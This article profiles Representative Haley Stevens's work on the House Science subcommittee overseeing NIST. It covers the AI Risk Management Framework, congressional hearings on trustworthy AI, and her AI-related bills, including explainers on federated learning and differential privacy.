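# Haley Stevens on the House Science Committee: trustworthy AI standards and funding for NIST

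## Stevens, her subcommittee and its power over NIST

Haley Stevens is a Democratic congresswoman from the suburbs north of Detroit. She entered the US House of Representatives in January 2019 and will leave it in January 2027. On arrival she became chair of the House Science Subcommittee on Research and Technology. When Republicans took the House in 2023, she became its ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party.

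The subcommittee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements, tests and voluntary standards. NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025. Stevens therefore had a formal role in overseeing an agency that handles much of the federal work on trustworthy AI. NIST and the committee use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is reliable, safe, secure, transparent, explainable, protective of privacy and free of harmful bias.

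### From the auto rescue to Congress

Stevens came to technology policy through manufacturing. In 2009, while in her twenties, she was chief of staff on the Treasury Department task force for the federal rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, and she later helped create a White House Office of Manufacturing Policy, according to Smart Industry's *Bringing digital-manufacturing street cred to Washington* (2019). In 2014 she joined the Digital Manufacturing and Design Innovation Institute, a Chicago research lab under UI Labs, and later directed its workforce development. The institute belonged to Manufacturing USA, a federally backed network in which companies, universities and government share research on production technology.

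Stevens won an open House seat in November 2018. Just before taking it, she told Smart Industry that the lab had taught her what government can do by bringing competing companies together around a shared research agenda. NIST produces standards in a similar way, and she has talked about the agency in much the same terms ever since.

Stevens's prepared remarks for a January 2026 subcommittee hearing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan include the words "As a former NIST employee", but her published biographies list no such job (*Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan*, 2026). *Haley's Bio*, from the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, lists the task force, the manufacturing office and "a manufacturing research lab". The congressional biography reproduced in *Stevens, Haley, 1983-*, an entry in the SNAC archival database, goes from the task force (2009 to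 2011) straight to "business executive". The phrase probably refers to her work at the Chicago institute, since NIST coordinates the Manufacturing USA network, but her employer there was UI Labs. She may also have left the line out when she spoke. In *Transcript*, the record of the hearing published by Lima-Strong (2026), she thanks "every NIST public servant" but doesn't mention having been one. Unless she held a post that her own biography omits, she worked alongside a NIST programme and not for NIST.

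### What the subcommittee covers and what its chair can do

The House Science Committee oversees NIST, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, along with civilian research at several other departments, according to *Midterms 2026*, a guide by Daniel (2026) for the American Institute of Physics. The committee splits this work among five subcommittees. The Research and Technology subcommittee handles general science policy, including the National Science Foundation, university research, science education, computing and information technology. It has also held the committee's hearings on NIST's budget and legal mandate.

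A subcommittee chair's main power is over the calendar. With the agreement of the full committee's chair, she chooses the hearings, their topics and most of the witnesses. Her staff can draft a bill, plan a hearing on it and press for a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. Stevens had this power as soon as she joined the committee. Democrats had just taken charge of its agenda for the first time in eight years, and they gave all five subcommittee chairs to new committee members, as Thomas (2019) reported in *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership*.

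Three months into her first term, Stevens chaired a hearing on NIST's budget at which the agency's director, Walter Copan, testified. The official record is the House Science Committee's *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019). In March 2020 Copan testified again at a hearing she held on reauthorizing the agency, which means rewriting the law that sets its duties. A chair can also convene people without a formal hearing. During the pandemic, Stevens held a bipartisan call with the heads of NIST's two manufacturing programmes about the supply of protective equipment and vaccines, as House Science Committee Democrats describe in *Research and Technology Subcommittee Chairwoman Stevens Holds Bipartisan Teleconference*.

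A ranking member can speak at hearings but, unlike the chair, does not set the schedule. The January 2026 hearing illustrates the difference. The Republican chair, Jay Obernolte of California, had picked a subject that suited his party. He spoke first and used part of his five minutes to promote two of his own bills, one of which would write CAISI into law. Stevens spoke next and spent most of her five minutes on cuts to NIST. She could question the witness, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, but she could not make the cuts the subject of the hearing. A ranking member can still introduce bills, offer amendments at a markup, write letters and talk to the press, but her bills get a vote only if the other party allows it or a larger package includes them.

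Stevens has spent two Congresses on each side of that line.

| Congress | Years | House majority | Stevens's post on the subcommittee | Her Republican counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116th | 2019–2021 | Democratic | Chair | Jim Baird, Indiana |
| 117th | 2021–2023 | Democratic | Chair | Mike Waltz, Florida |
| 118th | 2023–2025 | Republican | Ranking member | Mike Collins, Georgia |
| 119th | 2025–2027 | Republican | Ranking member | Jay Obernolte, California |

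Stevens's four years as chair ended in the month that NIST published the AI RMF, and before AISI existed. She did all her work on the institute while in the minority. These dates matter in judging how much credit she deserves.

She held other posts that touch on the subject. While Democrats had the majority, she was also vice chair of the full Science Committee, a post with less power than chairing a subcommittee. She sits on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In 2024 she was a member of the bipartisan House AI task force, which Obernolte led with the California Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December 2024 report had 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and Obernolte told the January 2026 hearing that one recommendation was to strengthen the science of AI evaluation and standards. Stevens agrees, but the report was by two dozen members and doesn't show who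 argued for what.

### What NIST does, and why a voluntary standard matters

NIST works out how to measure things, keeps the reference materials laboratories use to check their instruments, and publishes voluntary technical guidance. It cannot ban products or fine companies. Stevens (2019) said in her first budget hearing that most Americans, and possibly most members of Congress, do not know about the agency (*Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for NIST FY20 Budget Request Hearing*). Her examples of its work were smoke alarms, police body armor, cybersecurity and the first widely useful measurement standard for breast cancer diagnosis.

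Body armor shows how such work can become binding in practice without a regulator. A police department that buys vests has no ballistics laboratory, so it needs someone else to define what "stops a bullet" means and how to test it. The department can then write that requirement into a purchase order and compare manufacturers. Once enough buyers do this, a manufacturer that ignores the standard loses sales. Regulators, insurers and courts can also use the standard instead of writing their own definition.

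AI has few definitions of this kind. Two companies can both call a model safe or unbiased and mean different things, and customers have no agreed test for comparing their claims. NIST's AI work is supposed to fill this gap, which is also why the agency has support in both parties. At the 2026 hearing, the full committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin of Texas, praised its "nonregulatory standards" and its independent evaluations of models "that the private sector can trust". But because the standards are nonregulatory, a developer can ignore guidance it finds inconvenient, and a subcommittee that oversees only NIST cannot change that through oversight.

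### Authorization and appropriation

The subcommittee's power over NIST is also limited because Congress deals with an agency's work and its money in separate laws. An authorization creates a programme or sets its duties, and it may recommend a spending level. An appropriation provides the money an agency may spend in a fiscal year. The Science Committee writes authorizations. Daniel notes that agencies treat the sums in them as recommendations, while the binding figures come from the appropriations committees, where Stevens has no seat.

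Congress passed Stevens's main NIST bill in the summer of 2022 as part of the CHIPS and Science Act, a large law on semiconductors and research. The act provided money for chip factories but set only target funding levels for NIST's laboratories. That November, Stevens toured the agency's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and asked Congress to "fully fund" the act she had helped pass, according to a statement from House Science Committee Democrats, *Science Committee Members Stevens and Tonko Visit NIST* (2022).

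Authorization is still useful because a duty written into law outlasts the officials who favored it, whereas a new administration can rename or close an office that an earlier one set up on its own authority. That is the reason for bills to put CAISI into statute. But authorizers have little beyond publicity and persuasion to influence how many people NIST can employ next year. Stevens more or less said so at a January 2026 hearing: "We have authorizing ability, and it is important to just shine a light."

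### Her case for NIST

Stevens has made the same argument for NIST since 2019, and it starts with manufacturing. In 2026 she argued that nobody can talk about AI and American competitiveness without talking about Michigan manufacturing, or about the future of manufacturing without talking about NIST, "the little agency that could". When she delivered the remarks, she added that Michigan companies now use AI to design both products and factory floors.

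The NIST programme Stevens defends most often is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which has little to do with AI standards. It works through local centers to help small and medium-sized manufacturers adopt new technology. The first Trump administration tried to end its funding, and the second has tried again. In 2019 Stevens credited it with $16 billion in sales and more than 122,000 jobs created or retained in a single year, for $140 million of federal money. In 2026 she said that the Michigan center alone had created or saved 5,000 jobs in 2024.

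Figures like these are weak evidence for the extension programme, since a "retained" job might have survived anyway, and they don't measure the quality of NIST's AI guidance. The programme and the guidance are linked mostly through the budget. In 2019 the administration proposed raising NIST's funding for AI and quantum research while cutting the agency's overall budget by about $300 million. Stevens welcomed the increases but attacked the rest of the plan, warning that it would lay off 400 staff, including 17 percent of the agency's scientists and engineers. Tying AI to manufacturing lets her argue that a president cannot keep the fashionable part of NIST and cut the rest. That argument is reasonable, because AI evaluation draws on the same laboratories, statisticians and security specialists as the agency's other work. The connection is less convincing if it means that voluntary AI standards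 create factory jobs in Michigan, for which she has offered no direct evidence.

The other half of her case is foreign competition. When the House and Senate met in May 2022 to reconcile their versions of what became the CHIPS and Science Act, Stevens (2022), in *Conference Kickoff Meeting*, presented her NIST bill as support for manufacturing and for "U.S. competitiveness through research, technology, standards". When she was named ranking member again in February 2025, she said the country must "double down - not retreat" in a "race to win the mid-21st century" in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing (House Science Committee Democrats, *Science Committee Democrats Organize and Announce Subcommittee Ranking Members*, 2025).

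Stevens tends not to name China when she discusses NIST. Neither her 2019 budget statement nor her 2026 one mentions the country, although both Republican chairs brought up the Chinese Communist Party at the 2026 hearing. She is more direct on trade. In May 2026 her office publicized her bill to ban imports of Chinese cars and her call to process critical minerals in Michigan, where the work would mean "good Michigan jobs". On both subjects, she reasons that the country that leads in a technology gets the factories, and that federal investment in research and standards helps a country lead.

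This argument has an advantage in a divided Congress because it involves no new rules on companies and Republicans make it too. When Stevens introduced a bill in April 2025 to let NIST draw on private donations, her office's press release quoted Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, on staying ahead of "rapidly advancing adversaries". But the argument leaves little room for the harms AI might do. Stevens's only mention of the technology's risks in her 2026 opening statement was a warning that cuts would weaken standards for cybersecurity and privacy. She has said more at hearings on AI's risks.

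### Her position at the end of 2026

Stevens gave up her House seat to run for the Senate, and on 4 August 2026 she lost the Democratic primary to Abdul El-Sayed. She endorsed him at first, but on 1 November, two days before the general election, she switched to the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers. In *Haley Stevens faces push for removal from House Dem caucus* (Solender, 2026), several House Democrats said the party should expel her from its caucus, while others wanted to wait or thought it didn't matter because she was leaving anyway. Most of her staff resigned. As of November she was still a member of the caucus.

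El-Sayed won, and Democrats took both the House and the Senate. The next morning Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the full Science Committee, said she would seek its chair (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins a majority, so Stevens would have had a good claim to chair her subcommittee again if she had stayed in the House.

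The sources don't show whether she formally kept the ranking member post after 1 November. Her office's biography still lists it, but the page is undated. On 3 December, Nissen (2026) described her in *'This is false'* as an outgoing representative. Her term ends on 3 January 2027.

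## Hearings on trustworthy AI and the NIST risk framework

At the end of 2020, during Stevens's first term as chair, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act directed NIST to write what became the AI RMF. It also created a White House office to coordinate federal AI work and directed the National Science Foundation to fund research on trustworthy AI, according to the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Trustworthy AI* (2022). Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who then chaired the full committee, sponsored the bill and led the effort with the committee's senior Republican, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma. Stevens has generally said, accurately, that "this Committee" led the work, without claiming a special part for herself.

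NIST began drafting its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in July 2021. Elham Tabassi, who led the agency's trustworthy AI programme, told Stevens's subcommittee that NIST had asked the public for information, published a concept paper in December 2021, and released a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August (Tabassi, 2022, *Trustworthy AI*). NIST also held three workshops, and it published the finished framework on 26 January 2023.

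### What the framework asks of a lender

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include the qualities that NIST and the committee usually name, plus a few more. A system should be valid, meaning evidence shows it suits its intended use, and resilient enough to cope with unexpected events. Someone should be accountable for it, and users should be able to understand its output and learn how it works. The framework's wording on bias is cautious, since it says organizations should manage harmful bias but does not guarantee systems free of it.

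Validity and reliability are the basis of trustworthiness, since a system that does its job badly isn't trustworthy whatever its other merits. The characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate.

The practical part of the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software architects, describes them as setting up accountability, identifying a system's context and risks, testing for those risks, and responding to them. Credit scoring is a good example because Stevens named credit and housing as areas where biased AI had hurt disadvantaged people, and Tabassi said in 2022 that NIST was starting a project on bias in credit underwriting. Suppose a bank wants a model to decide who gets a personal loan.

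Under the framework's **Govern** function, the bank first decides who is responsible for the model, who can switch it off, and what it will require of the vendor if it buys the model. NIST recommends separating the people who build a model from the people who test it.

In the **Map** step, the bank then writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It should notice here that its repayment data cover only the people it lent to, so the model may learn the habits of earlier loan officers. The bank should also count rejected applicants among the people affected, even though they never use the software.

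**Measure.** The bank tests the model on old loans kept out of the training data. It counts the good borrowers the model would have refused and the defaulters it would have accepted. An overall error rate isn't enough, because it wouldn't show if the model refused 5 percent of good borrowers in one group and 15 percent in another. The bank also checks whether the model can give a usable reason for a refusal and whether anyone could extract personal data from it.

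Finally, under **Manage**, the bank ranks the problems and acts on them. It might retrain the model, send borderline cases to a loan officer or drop the project. If it goes ahead, it records the remaining risks and keeps monitoring the model, because a model can behave differently with real customers than it did in testing.

The framework sets no limit on the gap between the two groups. NIST advises organizations to stop development or deployment when risks are unacceptable, but leaves them to set their own risk tolerance where no law or industry rule does so. A bank could find the gap, document it, accept it and still say that it had used the AI RMF, although fair-lending law might prohibit the gap.

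### The September 2022 hearing

Stevens held her hearing on the framework on 29 September 2022. That was also the last day for public comments on the second draft, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST had already set January 2023 as its publication date and kept to it, so the hearing probably had little effect on the text.

Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked about artists whose work companies had used to train image generators without consent or payment. Tabassi replied that NIST had received comments on the problem and would discuss it in later drafts. The final framework states that training data may be subject to copyright, but others had evidently raised the issue before Ross, so it is hard to tell whether her question had any influence.

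Stevens opened by describing both the benefits and harms of AI. She wrote in her prepared text, *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on Managing the Risks* (2022), that ill-conceived or untested AI had "caused great harm". At the hearing, she said that it had "on occasion caused damage", according to the transcript, *Trustworthy AI* (House Science Committee, 2023). She wanted developers to be "thoughtful about what they're putting out into the world" and called for tools and standards to help them.

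The four witnesses all praised NIST's work or wanted more of it. Tabassi stressed that the framework would cover risks to individuals and society as well as to the organization using the AI. She gave the example of a cancer-screening tool, which has to be accurate but should also work for different groups of patients, protect their data, and explain its result differently to doctors and patients.

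Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, warned that AI makes bad decisions more efficient as well as good ones. Courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, he said, but the software actually predicts whether the person will be arrested and convicted again. The two differ if police watch some people more closely than others, and using the prediction can make that disparity worse. He wanted algorithms that outsiders could inspect and that explained their output.

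Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, presented AI as a race with China and Russia that the United States had to win. He liked NIST's approach because companies had helped shape it. Navrina Singh, the founder of Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, argued that no single measure of fairness could suit every use. She wanted standards for particular applications and regular public reports on how systems behave.

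Stevens's own questions were friendly and broad. She asked Tabassi whether work on the framework had revealed gaps in existing standards, and Tabassi pointed to bias and explainability. She asked Crenshaw whether NIST's work was useful to businesses. He said it was, and added that foreign competitors were trying to pack international standards bodies. When Stevens asked if he was suggesting more investment, he said he meant more participation. Stevens, who has a master's degree in philosophy, asked Isbell whether the Turing test, which asks if a machine can pass for a human in conversation, was still the right question. He said it wasn't, and that the effects on real people mattered more.

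Stevens came closest to addressing regulation in the second round, when she said companies were being criticized because they "haven't self-regulated" and asked where the balance lay. Crenshaw said that firms were hiring ethicists and that senior executives needed to be involved. Singh said that even companies trying to regulate themselves didn't know what "good" looked like. Stevens replied that ideas of "good" had been wrong before, then moved on without asking whether Congress should require anything.

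The witnesses disagreed about regulation. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who briefly chaired the hearing, asked Crenshaw whether business would support a law regulating AI. Crenshaw called prescriptive rules premature, though he wanted a national privacy law. Singh favored standards that would "mandate disclosures", partly because companies hold back their reports when they can't tell how competitors would compare. Isbell thought industry would not provide a remedy for people whose data had been misused, so the legal system had to. He also said companies had been slow to adopt known security techniques because they lacked an incentive. Tabassi, who spoke for NIST, which has no regulatory power, took no side.

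Isbell and Singh also differed on whether the field was making enough progress. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, asked if efforts to categorize and regulate AI's behavior were catching up with its complexity. Isbell said no, because the problems were growing exponentially and the solutions linearly. Singh saw some convergence on suitable measures.

Brad Sherman, another California Democrat, asked what anyone was doing to prevent a self-aware machine with ambitions of its own. Tabassi knew of no such research at NIST, and Isbell said researchers approached the matter in "simpler terms around preventing harm". The committee's charter had described artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-like abilities, as "likely decades away". In her closing remarks, Stevens dismissed the worry about AI replacing humanity and said the hearing was about changing culture. That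 was consistent with the harms she had emphasized all morning, but it left the most severe risks largely undiscussed.

### What Stevens asked for in October 2023

By the next hearing, ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed and Stevens was in the minority. The subcommittee met jointly with the Investigations and Oversight subcommittee on 18 October 2023 for *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (House Science Committee, 2023). Stevens was more specific in her prepared statement, *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (Stevens, 2023), than in her 2022 statement. She said the dangers were "not just the hypothetical but very much the here and now" and made three requests.

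Stevens wanted technical standards for different sectors and uses, since a financial system and a chatbot have different risks. Singh had made this argument the year before, and Stevens said the earlier hearing had taught the committee that context is critical. She also asked how NIST planned to get companies and public agencies to adopt the AI RMF. Finally, she was concerned that agencies and most companies using AI lacked people who understood its risks, and she thought general AI training programmes might overlook them.

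Some work on the first request was under way. Tabassi testified in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* that NIST had formed a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, which had attracted about 1,000 participants. The group was helping to write a profile, a version of the AI RMF for a particular technology or setting. NIST released that profile in July 2024. In April 2026 it published a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

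These profiles match what Stevens asked for, but NIST had started the first one before she spoke. They are guidance, not detailed technical standards, which have been slower to arrive. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

### Does regulation have to wait for measurement?

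In the 2023 statement, Stevens explained why she put NIST at the center of AI policy: "it's very hard to regulate what you can't measure." If a law requires an AI system to be "safe" and nobody agrees on a test, a company can't know whether it complies, and a regulator will struggle to prove that it doesn't. NIST concedes that experts haven't agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. Developers can game a metric, and laboratory results may not hold in actual use. Tabassi told the 2023 hearing that NIST's efforts were only a small part of the research needed.

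But a government can require companies to disclose what a system does, keep records or report accidents before anyone has a good way to measure risk. It can also hold them liable for damage. Singh's proposal reverses the order Stevens implied by requiring disclosures early, and the information in them would help people develop benchmarks.

The lending example also shows that better measurement can leave the hardest question unanswered. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 80 people in the first and 60 in the second would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so its approval rates would be 80 percent and 60 percent. To approve 70 percent of each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would default. Everything in this example can be measured, but someone still has to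 choose between equal approval rates and equal accuracy on other grounds. NIST likewise says that analysis can reveal a tradeoff but can't determine how an organization should resolve it.

Stevens's premise is a strong argument for funding NIST and a weaker one for postponing rules. She didn't use it to oppose regulation, and she said testing would "enable governance". But neither of her opening statements proposed a binding rule.

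### The dispute over voluntary standards

At the 2022 hearing, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the committee, argued against relying on voluntary guidance. He granted that it was early and that nobody wanted to overregulate, but asked Tabassi whether it was "naive to think that we can make this voluntary indefinitely". He said businesses would at some point need to know clearly what the government demanded of them. Tabassi answered that organizations would use the framework if it was valuable, and that those who had helped write it would have a stake in it. Beyer said he understood that NIST was not a regulator, and that the question would therefore come back to Congress.

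Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, defended the voluntary system, saying it lets industry lead, keeps competition open and builds consensus. Crenshaw argued that it also has some force, because agencies can act against a company that says it follows a guideline but doesn't. A firm that ignores the AI RMF and never claims to follow it doesn't run that risk of agency action.

A voluntary framework can also become a reason to put off a law. Crenshaw told McNerney that NIST's process should "work itself out first" before Congress decided on regulation, but NIST intends to keep updating it, so the process has no obvious end. NIST acknowledges that using the framework won't by itself give an organization the right incentives, which was roughly Isbell's complaint about industry.

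Banking shows how guidance and supervision can work together. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners to assess banks' AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence." The framework covers credit decisions (OCC, 2026), so a bank with a flawed lending model may have to justify it to an examiner. Many other users of AI have no comparable supervisor.

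Newer proposals would use NIST's expertise in a mandatory system. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes AI companies' oversight of themselves and calls for NIST and other agencies to define hazard levels and for independent examiners to check the safeguards. Like Stevens, it says regulators need a common measure first. It would also set a six-month deadline for producing that measure and impose consequences on companies that hide known risks.

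Beyer made the stronger case on the narrow point, since Tabassi did not explain what would happen to a company that declined to take part. Her reply works only if most organizations adopt the framework and change their practices as a result.

### How widely organizations use it

The evidence for that is thin. The 2022 charter said many US companies were looking to the AI RMF to help them cope with the European Union's planned AI law, which would require them to certify that they controlled certain risks. Crenshaw expected businesses to support the framework but wanted to see the final version. A year later, Tabassi testified that the framework had been "exceptionally well-received" and that public and private organizations in the United States and abroad were adopting it or building it into their own practices.

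Her testimony gave no count of users, and she was describing her own agency's product. NIST has better data on interest than on use. Besides the working group's 1,000 participants, more than 290 organizations had joined its AI consortium by March 2026, according to a slide presentation, NIST (2026). Joining a consortium doesn't show that a company tests its products differently. Even a reliable count of adopters would be hard to interpret, because NIST designed the framework so that organizations could apply it "in varying degrees". An adopter might run every test in it or just borrow its vocabulary for a policy document.

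### The revision since July 2025

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. If NIST reads this narrowly, it could cut the 2023 text's recommendation of "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams" and its mention of computing's environmental impact without changing the framework's four functions. A broader reading could affect the section on fairness and harmful bias. That would matter more for Stevens's position, since biased decisions on credit and housing were the harms she had singled out in 2022.

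NIST has not revised the framework quickly. In a March 2026 presentation to an outside advisory committee, it listed the revised framework as future work and described it as a resource that would advance "Administration priorities". In August, NIST still listed the revision as in progress on its online resource center, where it quoted the Action Plan's instruction above the 2023 text.

Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the original framework. The April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure still has "Trustworthy AI" in its title. In August, NIST invited comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for testing AI systems that cites the AI RMF's call for such testing.

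It is unclear whether Stevens has objected to the instruction, though the January 2026 hearing on the Action Plan gave her an opportunity.

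## AI bills she wrote or backed

These are the main bills on AI, or on NIST's capacity to work on it, that Stevens sponsored or cosponsored.

| Bill | Stevens's role | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act (H.R. 4355; Senate version S. 2904) | Cosponsor of the House version | Support research on deepfakes at the National Science Foundation and NIST | Law, December 2020, through the Senate version |
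| Promoting Digital Privacy Technologies Act (H.R. 847) | Sponsor | Support research on techniques that protect personal data, and promote their use | Passed the House, May 2022 |
| NIST for the Future Act of 2021 (H.R. 4609) | Sponsor | Reauthorize NIST, including its AI work | Law, August 2022, within the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Small Business AI Advancement Act (H.R. 9197, then H.R. 3679) | Cosponsor and Democratic lead | Have NIST write AI guidance for small businesses | Passed the House, February 2026 |
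| Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act | Co-lead with Jay Obernolte | Create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST | Advanced in the House, June 2024; reintroduced April 2025 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121) | Cosponsor | Keep a Chinese company's AI app off government devices | Introduced, February 2025 |

A sponsor introduces a bill and usually has the most say over its text, while other members can cosponsor it just by adding their names. "Co-lead" is an informal term for a cosponsor who helps develop or promote a bill from the start. Stevens has sponsored 110 bills and cosponsored 1,471, according to Legisletter's *Representative Haley Stevens, Democratic from Michigan*, so her name on a bill is weak evidence that she worked on it. She probably contributed least to the DeepSeek bill, which LegiPlex's *Haley Stevens 2025-2026 Regular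 Session* lists among her cosponsorships.

### The deepfake research law

The 2020 law that Stevens says she helped pass deals with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Its title refers to generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fakes, and the other tries to distinguish them from real examples. Each time the second network detects a fake, the first adjusts to make the next one harder to detect. This also makes deepfakes hard to police, because anyone with a copy of a good detector can train a generator to evade it.

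The law directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content, and NIST to support research on the measurements and standards that developers need to build tools for examining it. With those standards, a newspaper could compare detection software on a common test. The law doesn't ban deepfakes or require anyone to label them.

It is fair to say that Stevens "helped pass" the bill. She cosponsored the House version while she chaired the subcommittee responsible for both agencies. Its sponsor was Anthony Gonzalez, the Ohio Republican who later defended voluntary standards at her 2022 hearing. Congress enacted the Senate version, introduced by Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat.

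In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved another bill, H.R. 8893, that would have NIST support research and standards for detecting AI-generated content and disclosing its origin.

### The NIST bill inside the CHIPS and Science Act

Stevens had a much larger part in NIST's reauthorization. On 21 July 2021 she introduced H.R. 4609, whose full title is *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future Act of 2021* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021, p. 1). She introduced it with Mike Waltz, her Republican counterpart on the subcommittee, and with Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the leaders of the full committee. With all four leaders behind it, the bill was unlikely to fail in committee. IBM, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center also endorsed it.

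At the markup, Stevens offered a full replacement for the bill's text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 4609*. According to the committee's bill page, the House passed the measure on 4 February 2022 as part of the America COMPETES Act, its version of the package that became the CHIPS and Science Act. The committee filed its report on the standalone bill two weeks later.

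Much of the bill survived negotiations with the Senate. The US Code still groups the provisions under the name "National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future". The final act kept the first two subjects in the research title of Stevens's substitute, engineering biology and greenhouse gas measurement, as well as a section on AI.

Under that section, codified at *42 U.S.C. § 18937*, NIST's director "shall continue to support" the development of AI and carry out the agency's duties under the National AI Initiative Act. To do so, NIST is to expand its scientific staff and research infrastructure and support both measurement research for AI chips and standards and guidelines for "safe and trustworthy" AI. The qualities listed include accuracy, explainability, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety and security.

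The word "continue" is accurate, since the provision mostly confirmed work already under way. Months before the act passed, NIST had published a first draft of the AI RMF under an earlier law. The section also leaves the scale of the work to the agency and whoever sets its budget, so a director could claim to be complying with ten AI researchers or two hundred.

The measure does give the work some protection, though, because NIST would still have a legal duty to support standards for trustworthy AI if the Commerce Department closed CAISI. It is the only AI measure with Stevens as lead sponsor that became law.

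### Training a model without exposing the data

Stevens's privacy bill, H.R. 847, would have directed the National Science Foundation to support research on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are ways to use sensitive data while protecting the people it describes. It would also have had federal agencies, including NIST, promote their use. Hospital records, for example, could help train a model to detect cancer, but a hospital can't freely share them. Even with names removed, a rare diagnosis combined with a birth date and a postcode can identify a patient. A trained model can also reproduce parts of its training data.

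One such technique is federated learning, which trains a model without moving the records. A central server sends a copy of the model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the resulting adjustments to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the adjustments, updates the model and sends it out again.

The adjustments can themselves leak information about patients, so the hospitals may disguise them. For example, two hospitals could agree on a secret random number, which the first adds to its adjustment and the second subtracts from its own. The server can't work out either adjustment from one disguised figure, but when it adds the two figures, the random number cancels and leaves the correct total.

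Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result of an analysis. An old survey method shows the idea. A lender wants to know how many of its customers have missed a payment elsewhere. Each customer secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A customer who has never missed a payment will say "yes" a quarter of the time, so a "yes" doesn't prove that she has missed one.

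The lender can still estimate the share *p* of customers who have missed a payment, because the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. If 40 percent say "yes", the estimate for *p* is 30 percent.

Under the formal definition, changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number that sets the limit. In the survey, a customer who has missed a payment says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't does so with probability 1/4. The factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. To train a model this way, developers cap each record's influence on every adjustment to the model and then add random noise.

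The noise makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for small groups because they have fewer records to average the noise out. A lender that protects its applicants' privacy this way could therefore worsen the disparities in credit that Stevens has warned about. The kind of research she proposed might reduce that harm.

The committee favorably reported H.R. 847, as MeriTalk noted on its *Rep. Haley Stevens* page, and the House passed it in May 2022, but it never became law. At her September 2022 hearing, Stevens described the bill as part of the CHIPS and Science Act, which had become law seven weeks earlier. Her written statement from the same day correctly said the bill was awaiting a Senate vote. The act's AI section does mention privacy, so she may have meant that the act included some of her aims.

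### Guidance for small businesses

The Small Business AI Advancement Act, which has a Republican sponsor, has been Stevens's most successful AI bill since Republicans took the House. It would have NIST publish standards, best practices and case studies to help small companies choose and use AI. A machine shop with ten employees has nobody to work through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it might use a short guide to testing software that inspects parts, with an example from a similar shop.

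Mike Collins, then chair of the subcommittee, introduced the first version, H.R. 9197, with Stevens in 2024. The full committee approved it on 11 September, one of nine AI bills it passed by voice vote that day. In the transcript in Hendrix's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024), Stevens says the bill is modelled on NIST's cybersecurity guidance for small businesses and that she is "always excited by the prospect of NIST serving as a convener". Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, won an amendment to involve NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

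That Congress ended before the bill became law, and Collins and Stevens tried again with H.R. 3679. The House passed it by voice vote on 23 February 2026 and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee the next day, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 3679*. The House used a procedure meant for uncontroversial bills. It limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority.

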